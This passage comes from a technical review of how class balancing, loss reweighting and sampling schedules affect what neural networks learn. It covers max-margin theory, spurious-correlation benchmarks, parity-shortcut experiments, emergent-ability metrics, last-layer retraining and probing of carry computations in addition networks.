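Gradient measurements partly support the forgetting explanation. Huang and colleagues looked at the neurons most involved in the comparison task and compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity averaged about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with wide variation between batches, and was almost exactly zero in the billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the smaller model's task neurons more, but a positive average doesn't directly show that this training erased what they had learned.

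The comparison task also differs from addition because a small model that had not learned the secret ordering had no simple heuristic that was right on nearly every pair. Raising the frequency helped models develop a feature they had lacked, whereas a network that adds with the two-column heuristic would have to replace or extend a method that already works on most sums.

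## When balancing does not help or makes things worse

Multiplying the loss on rare examples by a larger factor changes the average gradient in the same way as drawing those examples more often. But this weighting may have almost no lasting effect if the network trains long enough to fit all its data. Balancing can also fail because it repeats the same few rare examples or removes a correlation that was helping the network learn.

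### Why long training cancels the factors

When a linear classifier can separate the positive training examples from the negative ones, gradient descent on the logistic loss never quite finishes, because larger weights can always lower the loss by making the predictions more confident. The decision boundary depends only on the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. The factors therefore have a lasting effect only if they change the direction that training approaches.

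For an example with a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^−m. Multiplying it by a factor w gives

w e^−m = e^−(m − ln w).

A factor of 256 thus has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500. As the margins grow, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the boundary moves to the position farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Copying an example or raising its factor doesn't move this max-margin boundary, because it depends on where the examples lie.

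Suppose the nearest positive example is at 1 on a line, the nearest negative one is at −1, and the classifier's output is ax + b. The max-margin boundary is at 0. If the positive example's loss is multiplied by 256, the best b for a given a puts the boundary at −ln 256 / (2a), which is −0.55 when a is 5, −0.28 when a is 10 and −0.06 when a is 50. The slope a grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the shift requires about squaring the number of steps.

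Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the weights of a linear classifier trained on separable data approach the max-margin direction, whatever fixed positive factors multiply the examples' losses. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps. Training is faster when examples near the boundary have larger factors.

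If no boundary separates the data, the balancing factors permanently affect the part of the solution that deals with the inseparable examples. They have a similar effect when a network is too small to implement the general algorithm.

### Deep networks and four remedies

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same effect in deep networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weighting factors ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the factors strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer clearly depended on the factors.

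Networks with different factors agreed on 82% of test labels on average, and networks that differed only in random seed agreed on 78%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which should raise agreement. Still, changing the factors seems to matter no more than changing the seed.

The effect also faded when they trained BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only after more than 100 passes over the training data. BERT usually gets three or four passes on such a task, so the factors would still matter in a normal run. Stopping early is therefore one remedy, although the stopping time then determines how much effect the factors have.

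A penalty on large weights also preserves some of the effect. In the example on the line, a penalty that stops *a* at 5 leaves the boundary at about −0.55, and a weaker one that stops *a* at 10 leaves it at about −0.28. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty helped in their networks, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. But they say nobody knows how to choose a penalty that gives the factors the intended strength. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this caveat and describes methods that learn the factors during training.

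A different loss function could remove the problem. Xu and colleagues' proof requires a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows. If the loss fell as 1/m instead, the same calculation would put the boundary at −0.88 no matter how large a became.

The fourth remedy is to change the sample. When Byrd and Lipton removed some images of one class, the trained networks assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest discarding examples from the common class as an alternative to reweighting when the training set is large enough.

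### Repeating a small pool of rare examples

A network with enough capacity can fit a rare example by memorising it, and a larger factor only makes it memorise the example sooner. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using three datasets where a shortcut works for most examples but not all. The first contained celebrity photographs, and the task was to recognise blond hair, which was much more common among the women. The second contained photographs of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds, and the task was to tell the two kinds apart. The third dataset was artificial.

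They weighted the loss in each group (such as blond men) so that every group had the same total influence. They then varied the model's size and measured the worst-group error, which is the error rate in the group the model gets wrong most often.

| Data | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
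| Artificial | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models classified every training example correctly, including the rare ones, and had a lower average test error than the small models. The small models could not memorise the rare examples, so the factors pushed them towards features that worked in every group.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. Their artificial dataset has 3,000 examples, and the shortcut is wrong for 10% of them, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 300. The intended feature is noisy, and the best rule based on it alone gets about 16% wrong, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 480. When the groups are equal in size, the shortcut is wrong for half the examples, and a model that uses it has to memorise 1,500. In that setting, large models did better on the worst group than small ones, as these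 counts would suggest. The counts are approximate because they ignore rules that combine the two features.

Discarding most of the majority examples worked much better than reweighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a related proof for max-margin classifiers when extreme values are common. Larger groups contain more extreme examples, which help set the boundary, so cutting all groups to the same size lowers the worst-group error.

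A million random sums include only about 22 with a carry chain of length 6 or more, so matching the balanced mixture would mean repeating each of them about 20,000 times. A network could store all 22 answers in about 770 bits. A sampler that constructs new sums instead provides about 455,000 different ones per million problems, out of about two quadrillion possible. Memorised answers are then almost useless in the next batch, so the network can lower its loss only by learning a rule that works on sums it has not seen.

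A little repetition can still help. Nguyen et al. and Gangavarapu et al. each added one extra copy of the harder examples, and test accuracy rose. Researchers can't generate new photographs of blond men as easily as new sums, so with natural data they often have to choose between repeating rare examples and discarding common ones.

### Evidence in favour of simple balancing

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) balanced classes or groups by discarding or reweighting examples. Both approaches matched the best of the more elaborate methods of the time on the group where a model performs worst. They also trained faster and needed no extra settings.

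This seems to conflict with the failure of reweighting in large models. Idrissi and colleagues also found that knowing each example's group matters more when choosing among trained models than during training, which may explain the difference. Someone who picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data may well pick one that stopped training early or had a strong weight penalty, and reweighting still has an effect in such models.

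Improving accuracy on rare groups can lower accuracy on ordinary data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that linear regression has a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and lowering the ordinary test loss. The general algorithm for addition has no such trade-off, but a network too small to represent it might.

### A task where added imbalance helps

Balancing can make things worse even when rare examples are plentiful and varied. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to answer according to whether the largest number was odd or even. In the sequence 3, 8, 17, 4, 1, both the largest number and the sum (33) are odd, so the shortcut works. If the last number is 2 instead, the sum is 34 and the shortcut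 fails.

The ratio r is the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. In random sequences, r is almost exactly 0.5, so natural sampling is already balanced for this task. Chou and Hoang created the imbalance by selecting sequences.

Each network trained on 16,384 examples for 15,000 passes. The test set contained 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut was always wrong. Each network was tested every 100 passes and counted as generalising if it got every sequence right in any one of these tests. The table shows the share of 30 random seeds for which the network generalised.

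| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At r = 0.9, the one-layer networks learned the shortcut and nearly all kept it. Most of the larger two-layer networks also learned the shortcut, but then learned the sum. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number instead of the largest, the two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs.

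Many of these successes did not last. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks reached a perfect test score at r = 0.9, but only six kept the general solution, and the other 15 fell back almost to the level of the shortcut. Some runs with the weaker weight decay used in the table also regressed, so the table's percentages include networks that found the right rule but later lost it.

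Depth did not always help either. In another task, the network had to find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, and the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number. A shortcut unrelated to the answer would be right a third of the time. The one-layer, one-head networks and the two-layer, two-head networks both generalised in 27% of runs with r at 0.15, but the one-layer networks did better at 0.33 (7% against 3%) and at 0.5 (50% against 17%). Chou and Hoang have no explanation for why the deeper networks did worse. Imbalance still helped in this task, so its benefit is more general than that of a second layer.

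### Whether the shortcut strengthens the exceptions

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut amplifies the gradient from its exceptions. Once the network gets the examples that fit the shortcut right with high confidence, they contribute little to the gradient, much as in gradient starvation, while the exceptions still contribute a lot. On this account, a two-layer network has enough capacity to use that signal to build a new circuit, but in a one-layer network the two rules compete for the same weights.

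At r = 0.9, the measured gradient from the exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples in one-layer, one-head networks, and 16.8 times as large in two-layer, two-head networks. But these ratios come from separate sets of equal size, whereas exceptions make up only a tenth of the training data.

Suppose a network relies on the shortcut alone and gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its error is 0.1 on each example that fits the shortcut and 0.9 on each exception, so each exception has nine times the effect. The totals are equal, though:

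0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9.

We would therefore expect a ratio of about nine from a network stuck on the shortcut, where the two groups pull equally hard in opposite directions. The one-layer networks fit this description well, since the two groups' gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

The ratio of 16.8 is large enough for the exceptions to outweigh the rest. But it varied widely between runs, and it describes the end of training, by which time most of these networks had at some point found the general rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that the network's reorganisation itself reduced the gradient from the shortcut's examples, so the high ratio would be partly a result of the reorganisation rather than its cause.

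The remainder task with the first number as the shortcut is harder to explain by amplification. At r = 0.15, the best guess from the first number alone is right only about 42.5% of the time, so guessing this way can't bring the loss close to zero on any large group of examples. Yet 93% of the two-layer, two-head networks generalised, compared with none at r = 0.33.

Measurements inside the networks do support the claim that some networks replaced the shortcut with something else. At r = 0.9, the two-layer, two-head networks that generalised ended up placing an average of 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% for those that did not. To identify heads that served the general rule, Chou and Hoang switched off individual heads and patched their states between examples. These interventions help show what a head does, but they don't establish that larger gradients from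 the exceptions caused it to change, and the researchers leave tests of that to future work. One possible test is to keep r at 0.9 but scale down the exceptions' gradient after the network has learned the shortcut, and see whether it still learns the sum.

### The shortcut as a source of useful features

The results also fit another explanation, an inference that Chou and Hoang did not test. Imbalance may help because it makes the answer correlate with an easier feature that the general rule also needs. To find the parity of a sum, the network has to distinguish odd numbers from even ones. In balanced data, no single number helps predict the answer. At r = 0.9, the parity of one number predicts the answer 90% of the time, which gives gradient descent a strong signal for learning which numbers are odd. The network can then use what it learned on the other four numbers. Biased inputs help with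 parities of bits in a similar way.

This would explain why imbalance in either direction helps in the remainder tasks, since a shortcut that is unusually often wrong still carries information. It is also consistent with a measurement of how well the attention heads' outputs separated odd numbers from even ones, where the highest possible score is 0.867. When the shortcut was at its strongest, two-layer, two-head networks had already reached 0.80 at r = 0.9, compared with 0.29 at r = 0.5. The one-layer, one-head networks scored 0.74 at r = 0.9 but never generalised, so learning which numbers are odd is not enough by itself to generalise.

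An easier version of the task suggests that balanced data is not harmful in itself. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks generalised at every value of r, in all ten runs. There are 161,051 such sequences, so the training set could cover about a tenth of them, compared with 0.5% in the harder version. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a network on balanced data with number embeddings that already encode whether each number is odd or even. If it generalised, the imbalance would have been useful mainly for helping networks learn parity.

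Chou and Hoang present their result as a warning about discarding majority examples, because doing so moves r towards the value that worked worst. However, they did not test any balancing method, and the bird photographs differ from the parity task because each part of a bird's appearance gives some information about its species, even when the background doesn't. Gradient descent therefore still has useful features to learn after the background's correlation with species is removed.

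### Unequal results from equal data

Equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) combined an easy image task, separating flowers from aquatic mammals, and a hard one, separating medium-sized mammals from carnivores, into a single task. Both original tasks contributed the same number of images, and the task an image came from did not predict its label.

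They first trained a separate network on each group and recorded the difference in test accuracy, then trained one network on both. If the separate networks scored, say, 95% and 85%, and the joint network scored 94% and 80%, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 14, an amplification factor of 1.4. In the experiment, the joint network learned the easy group much faster. It eventually reached perfect training accuracy on both groups, but its gap in test accuracy stayed larger than the gap between the separate networks.

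The gap was widest after a few training steps and then narrowed slightly. Stopping early, which preserves the effect of reweighting, could therefore worsen this kind of disparity. Bell and Sagun found similar amplification in two realistic tasks, estimating age from photographs of people in different racial groups and recognising household objects from homes with different incomes. Once they had identified the weaker groups, collecting more data or oversampling gave positive but preliminary results.

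They also found that the difficulty of a pair of classes depends on the model and is hard to predict from the images alone. The same may be true of carry chains. Giving every length an equal share is a convenient starting point, but there is no reason to expect it to be best for every network.

Balancing classes does even less when a shortcut works in all of them. In *Delving Deep into Simplicity Bias for Long-Tailed Image Recognition*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a ten-class set of the stacked digit-and-photograph images described earlier. They trained one network on images whose digit always matched the class, and another on images with random digits, so that only the photograph was useful. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, the first network was 26 percentage points less accurate than the second at recognising the photographs alone. With classes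 of equal size, the gap was still 16 points. The digit still predicted the class perfectly, because balancing added no images on which it was wrong.

### A null result for sampling schedules

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) tested whether image classifiers benefit from extra training on examples they tend to forget. They took a convolutional network and a transformer, both pretrained on a large image collection, and fine-tuned them on retinal scans in seven classes of very unequal size and on photographs of 200 bird species.

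After every pass, the researchers recorded which training images each network classified correctly. Some images were fragile, meaning that they switched repeatedly between right and wrong. These were partly the same from run to run, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59, so the measure of fragility was fairly stable. The researchers compared uniform sampling with balancing the classes, showing easy images first, showing hard images first, and sampling fragile images more often. Every method drew the same number of images per pass.

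None of the 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On the retinal scans, the ratio of the highest to the lowest sampling probability ranged from 2.7 to 28, but the convolutional network's accuracy stayed between 90.2% and 91.7%, compared with 91.3% for uniform sampling. The largest differences were drops in accuracy. On the bird photographs, showing easy images first lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by about three percentage points.

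Daga and Ramu suggest that the networks didn't need the extra repetition. Among images that a network forgot at least once, those it currently got right had a 2% to 5% chance of being wrong after the next pass, while those it got wrong had a 47% to 70% chance of being right again. Sampling images more often also adds no new ones. The rarest retinal class had about 19 training images, so balancing the classes showed the network each one about 11 times per pass.

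The null result is weak evidence against small gains, because with three seeds per method, the study could reliably detect only differences of about four percentage points or larger. It also tested networks that already had useful features before fine-tuning, and it measured average performance on ordinary test images. A network trained from scratch on random sums has a more obvious gap in its training, because it may never have seen a long carry chain.

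### Conditions under which balance helps

Taken together, these experiments and the ones on addition suggest that balancing is most likely to teach a network a more general rule when five conditions hold:

- The strata separate cases where the shortcut works from cases where it fails.
- The network can represent the more general rule.
- The rare cases are numerous and varied enough that memorising them is harder than learning the rule.
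- Part of the rule is useful before the network has learned all of it, even once the shortcut no longer works.
- The new mixture does not create another shortcut.

Addition with freshly generated carry chains easily meets the first and third conditions, and it can meet the second if the network is large enough and the format is suitable. It also meets the fourth, because the network solves more of the balanced problems with each additional column it looks back. In the parity task, by contrast, adding up four of the five numbers does not improve accuracy.

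A simple carry-chain sampler fails the fifth condition unless it also includes long runs of nines that receive no carry.

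## Telling a changed computation from a changed score

When researchers switch to even sampling in both training and testing, the score can change for three reasons. The network may have learned a different internal computation. It may compute the same features as before but use them differently to produce its answer. Or the network may be no different, and the score changed because the new test includes cases that the old one left out.

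### Two training sets and two tests

Accuracy on a mixture of strata, like the loss, is an average weighted by each stratum's share. The two-column heuristic fails on every carry chain of length 3 or more, so a network that follows it scores about 96% on random ten-digit sums and 27% on balanced ones, even though its computation is the same on both.

To separate this effect from a real change, researchers can train one network on random sums and another on balanced sums, then give both networks both tests. The gap between one network's two scores shows how much the random test missed, while comparing the networks on the same test shows what the training changed. If both networks score 96% on the random test and 27% on the balanced test, balanced training had no visible effect.

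A large effect in this design can still come from a small change in the rule:

| Rule the network follows | Random test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back two columns, then assumes no carry | 96.4% | 27% |
| Looks back two columns, then assumes a carry | about 95.5% | about 96% |
| General algorithm | 100% | 100% |

Switching from the first rule to the second raises the balanced score by 69 points, but the network looks back no further than before. The gain comes only from the shortcut that balanced chains create. If half of the long runs of nines in the test received no carry, both two-column rules would get about half of those problems wrong.

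The test also needs enough problems of each kind. A balanced test of 1,000 sums has about 91 for each chain length, so if the accuracy for each length is near 50%, the test measures it only to within about 10 points.

### Strata left out of training

A harder test uses strata that were absent from the training set. Suppose researchers train a network on ten-digit sums with carry chains of up to six columns, then test it on chains of seven to ten. A rule that checks back six columns and then assumes no carry gets every one of these test sums wrong. The test numbers are the same length as the training numbers, so unfamiliar digit positions can't explain a failure.

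The test should also include equally long runs of nines that receive no carry, because a rule that assumes a carry after six nines would otherwise pass. A network that gets both kinds right must be using information from beyond the sixth column. Researchers can attribute this result to the sampling only if they also show that a network trained on random sums fails the same test.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a network may come close to the right program without matching it exactly. Zhou and colleagues do not expect a transformer to be perfect at every length, since training is noisy and computers store numbers with limited precision. If a network has nearly learned the program, its accuracy would probably decline gradually as chains get longer, whereas a rule with a fixed look-back fails abruptly at one length. Zhou and colleagues report some evidence that their networks carry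 out the intended program for counting.

### Equal amounts of training

Adding rare sums to an existing training set also means more examples and often more training steps, either of which could raise the score. The simplest control is to train both networks on the same number of examples for the same number of steps.

Another control matches the number of long chains in the random and balanced training sets. About 20 million random ten-digit sums contain as many chains of length 6 or more as one balanced batch of 1,000. If a network trained on the matched random set did as well as one trained on the balanced set, balanced sampling would have saved time without changing the result, as in Charton's base-30 experiment on common divisors.

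The length of training matters for either control. Because of grokking, a single early comparison may catch the slower network just before it generalises.

### All-or-nothing scores

A sudden rise in accuracy can come from a switch to a new computation or from the way the model is scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly and unpredictably as language models get larger.

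Suppose a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^L, and the average number of wrong digits is L(1 − p). For a five-digit answer:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average wrong digits | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, the share of fully correct answers rose sharply with model size, while the number of tokens that needed changing to reach the right answer fell smoothly. When tested on more problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing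 scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different digits are not independent. In carry chains, this dependence makes the effect stronger. On a ten-digit sum with a chain of length 10, a rule that looks back k columns gets 10 − k digits wrong. The share of fully correct answers on these sums therefore stays at 0% as k rises from 0 to 9, then jumps to 100% at k = 10. A network that slowly extended its look-back would seem to learn the algorithm all at once. Counting wrong digits on these sums would show the gradual improvement, but averaging over random sums would not, because a rule that looks back two columns already gets more than 99% of those digits right.

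Other researchers doubt that scoring explains every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to improve only once the loss on ordinary text had fallen below a threshold, even when it was measured by the probability of the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for sudden gains, which divides the total gain by the median step between successive models. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the final jump of 70 points.

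### Many random seeds

Chance differences between training runs can also produce a sudden gain. Suppose sampling has no effect and every network has an even chance of learning long carries. If researchers train one network with each sampler, there is a 1/4 chance that only the network trained with the balanced sampler succeeds. With three networks per sampler, the chance that all three trained with the balanced sampler succeed and the other three fail is 1/64.

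In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks of each size on addition, with index hints and the units digit written first. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that did well on the 40-digit numbers and one that did badly.

An average score doesn't show whether networks split into those that succeed and those that fail. If successful networks score 95% and the others 5%, raising the share of successes from 40% to 70% raises the average from 41% to 68%. The average would rise just as much if every network went from 41% to 68%. Researchers have to report individual scores to distinguish a better chance of success from a general improvement.

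In these experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the average rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found two groups, so scoring alone doesn't explain the split. Single-layer networks of any width never succeeded on the longer numbers, though they were perfect on the lengths in training. A comparison of samplers that used only such networks could wrongly suggest that sampling makes no difference.

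Zhao and colleagues also varied the training mixture of a language model. They randomized the weights in the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from 2024. They then continued its training on different mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 80 seeds for each mixture.

When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some models still scored near 0%, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The low-scoring and higher-scoring models differed mainly in whether they used the right format, so a jump in score on such an exam doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained new knowledge.

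Scores that fall into two groups suggest that the networks learned two kinds of solution, but they don't show how either solution computes its answers. Researchers also need to know which features the networks had before the data changed.

### Features that exist before balancing

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image networks on three versions of the water bird and land bird photographs described earlier. The versions differed in how often the background matched the kind of bird. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers tested each network on birds in front of ordinary backgrounds and on similar pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group it classified worst.

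| Training pictures with a matching background | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Balanced training raised accuracy over the 95% version by 18 points on ordinary backgrounds but by only one point on grey ones. The networks had learned to recognise the birds about equally well and differed mainly in how strongly the background influenced their answers.

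The researchers then took networks trained on the unbalanced data, kept all but the last layer fixed, and fitted a new last layer to a small set with equal numbers from each group. The last layer only computes weighted sums of existing features, so refitting it cannot create new ones. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% for birds and from 46.9% to 88.3% for blond hair in the celebrity photographs. On ordinary data, however, average accuracy for birds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

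In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether more elaborate training gives networks better features. One method, group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On the bird photographs, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, the figures were 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Across six image and text datasets, no method they tried, including reweighting, beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layer had been refitted.

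For these datasets, balancing seems to change mainly how networks use features they already have, many of which come from pretraining. A network trained on ImageNet but never on the bird photographs reached 88.2% with only a new last layer. A network that started from random weights did much worse on the birds and on satellite images. Addition networks trained from scratch have no pretraining to supply features for carrying, so the bird results may be weak evidence about them.

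Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a digit stacked above another picture, like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new classifier could recover the lower picture's class from the network almost as well as from a network trained on the lower pictures alone. When the digit always predicted the label, this still worked if the lower picture was clothing or another digit, but not if it was a car or truck. A few training images that break the shortcut may therefore be enough for a network to learn another feature, even if it still relies mostly on the shortcut.

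### What later work adds

Last-layer retraining could work because of the balanced data or because of the retraining itself. Earlier researchers had found that it helped even when the fresh data was as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that networks represent all training examples of a class almost identically, so that fresh examples give the last layer better information. Their measurements did not support this explanation, because the representations did not seem to become that similar within the usual length of training.

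Instead, they found that retraining did not help when the new data had the same group proportions as the training data, but helped a lot when the new data was better balanced. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. One of them gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. These results support the view that balance is what matters, even when only the last layer is retrained.

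A higher worst-group score doesn't guarantee that the network has stopped using the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained a patch unrelated to the diagnosis. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. Retraining may have partly moved the errors from one group to the other.

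### Why a decodable feature is not an algorithm

A feature is decodable if a probe can read it from a network's internal state. The networks trained on unbalanced bird photographs contained a decodable bird feature but still misclassified birds because of the background. Decodability shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

A network also needs to combine its features correctly. In a parity problem, every bit can be decoded perfectly from the input, but no weighted sum of two bits with a single cut-off gives the right parity for all four combinations. A new last layer trained on such features would fail however well balanced its training data was. In the bird example, the earlier layers had already done most of the necessary computation.

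Probes can make the opposite error by doing part of the computation themselves. Suppose a network stores the three column sums of a three-digit addition but never works out any carries. A probe could calculate

100 × hundreds sum + 10 × tens sum + units sum

and check whether the total is at least 1,000. For 381 + 619, the column sums are 9, 9 and 10, so the total is exactly 1,000 and a carry enters the thousands. This is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is just what a linear probe computes. The probe would find the carry every time, although the network contained only the column sums.

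Researchers can partly guard against this by running the same probe on an untrained network or on one trained for a different task, as Izmailov and colleagues did with the ImageNet network. Probes also differ in how they weight the same features. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), probes are less prone to shortcuts after whitening, which rescales features so that they vary equally and independently. A probe's failure may therefore be due to the choice of probe as much as to the network.

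### Changing internal states

Researchers have to change a stored carry to find out whether the network uses it. The sums 381 + 619 = 1000 and 381 + 618 = 0999 differ only in the units, but the carry from the units in the first sum passes through two columns that each add to nine and changes the leading digit. If copying an internal state from the first problem into the second changes the leading digit from 0 to 1, that state must contain information that passed through both nines. A network that follows the two-column heuristic writes 0 in both cases, so copying its state would not change the leading digit.

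*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* contains a more exact version of this test for multiplication. If an internal state stands for a carry, replacing it with the state for a carry smaller by Δ should lower the answer digit by Δ, wrapping from 0 to 9 if necessary. For the fourth digit from the right, this happened in 95% to 100% of cases for every Δ tested. (A Δ of 10 is uninformative because it leaves the digit unchanged.) For the next three digits to the left, the replacement had only part of the expected effect.

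Replacing a state may have little effect on the answer even when the state contains the relevant information, because the network may also store that information elsewhere. A large effect can also be uninformative. For example, replacing the state after the last layer always changes the answer, because that state alone determines the output.

The paper suggests a way to tell whether the network stores the carry itself or the carry plus the column sum. The two problems would need column sums with different last digits. Suppose the first has a column sum of 47 and a carry of 10, for a total of 57, and the second has a column sum of 43 and a carry of 5, for a total of 48. Copying the carry from the first problem into the second would give 53 and a digit of 3, while copying the total would give 57 and a digit of 7.

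None of these interventions reveals the effect of sampling unless researchers repeat them on networks trained with different samplers.

### Going back to natural sampling

Further training on random sums tests whether a new computation lasts. A network that always predicts a carry after two nines would be wrong in about half of those cases, so its confidence should soon drift back towards one half. The general algorithm gives the right answer on every random sum, so this training should not push a network away from it.

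Weight decay could still erode parts of the algorithm that only long chains need, because training on random sums rarely strengthens them. The experiment also needs a control group that continues on balanced sums for the same number of steps. In Chou and Hoang's parity experiments, many networks lost the general rule even though their training data didn't change. Without a control group, researchers could mistakenly attribute such a loss to the return to natural sampling.

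A network can lose accuracy while keeping the features it has learned. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks for longer with reweighting or group DRO, worst-group accuracy often fell considerably. Accuracy after refitting the last layer hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had kept the features but begun to use them differently. Refitting the last layer after a return to natural sampling would help distinguish a lost feature from one that is still present but given too little weight, at least where a weighted sum of features is enough to give the answer.

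### The tests applied to the main experiments

Huang and colleagues came closest to linking sampling with a new internal feature, because they varied how often a task appeared in training, tracked the feature as it developed and intervened on it. None of the addition experiments in the table did all three.

| Experiment | Most informative test | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, addition | Random and balanced training, then chains longer than any in training | Sampling changed the rule, but its internal form is unknown |
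| *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* | Patching of carries in accurate networks | The networks compute long carries, but the role of sampling is unclear |
| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* | Patching with matched column sums | The network uses a carry, and the format made the measured difference |
| Charton, common divisors | Several training distributions, with a test balanced by divisor | Most samplers lengthened the list used by the same rule |
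| *The Confidence Shortcut* | The same weights with a different answer order | The usual order hid an existing ability |
| Qin and colleagues, grammar | 50 seeds, on sentences where the two rules disagree | The data changed which rule networks followed, without an internal test |
| Zhang and colleagues, logic | Two samplers, each used for training and testing | Neither sampler taught a general algorithm |
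| Carvalho and colleagues, grokking | Subclasses thinned out or removed | Rare examples changed the final score, but the computation is unknown |
| Chou and Hoang, parity | 30 seeds, on sequences where the shortcut always fails | Imbalance helped larger networks find a new rule, for reasons still unclear |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, birds | A new last layer on fixed features | Balancing mainly changed the use of existing features |
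| Huang and colleagues, rare tasks | Varied task frequency, with patching in a trained model | More frequent examples helped a new feature develop |
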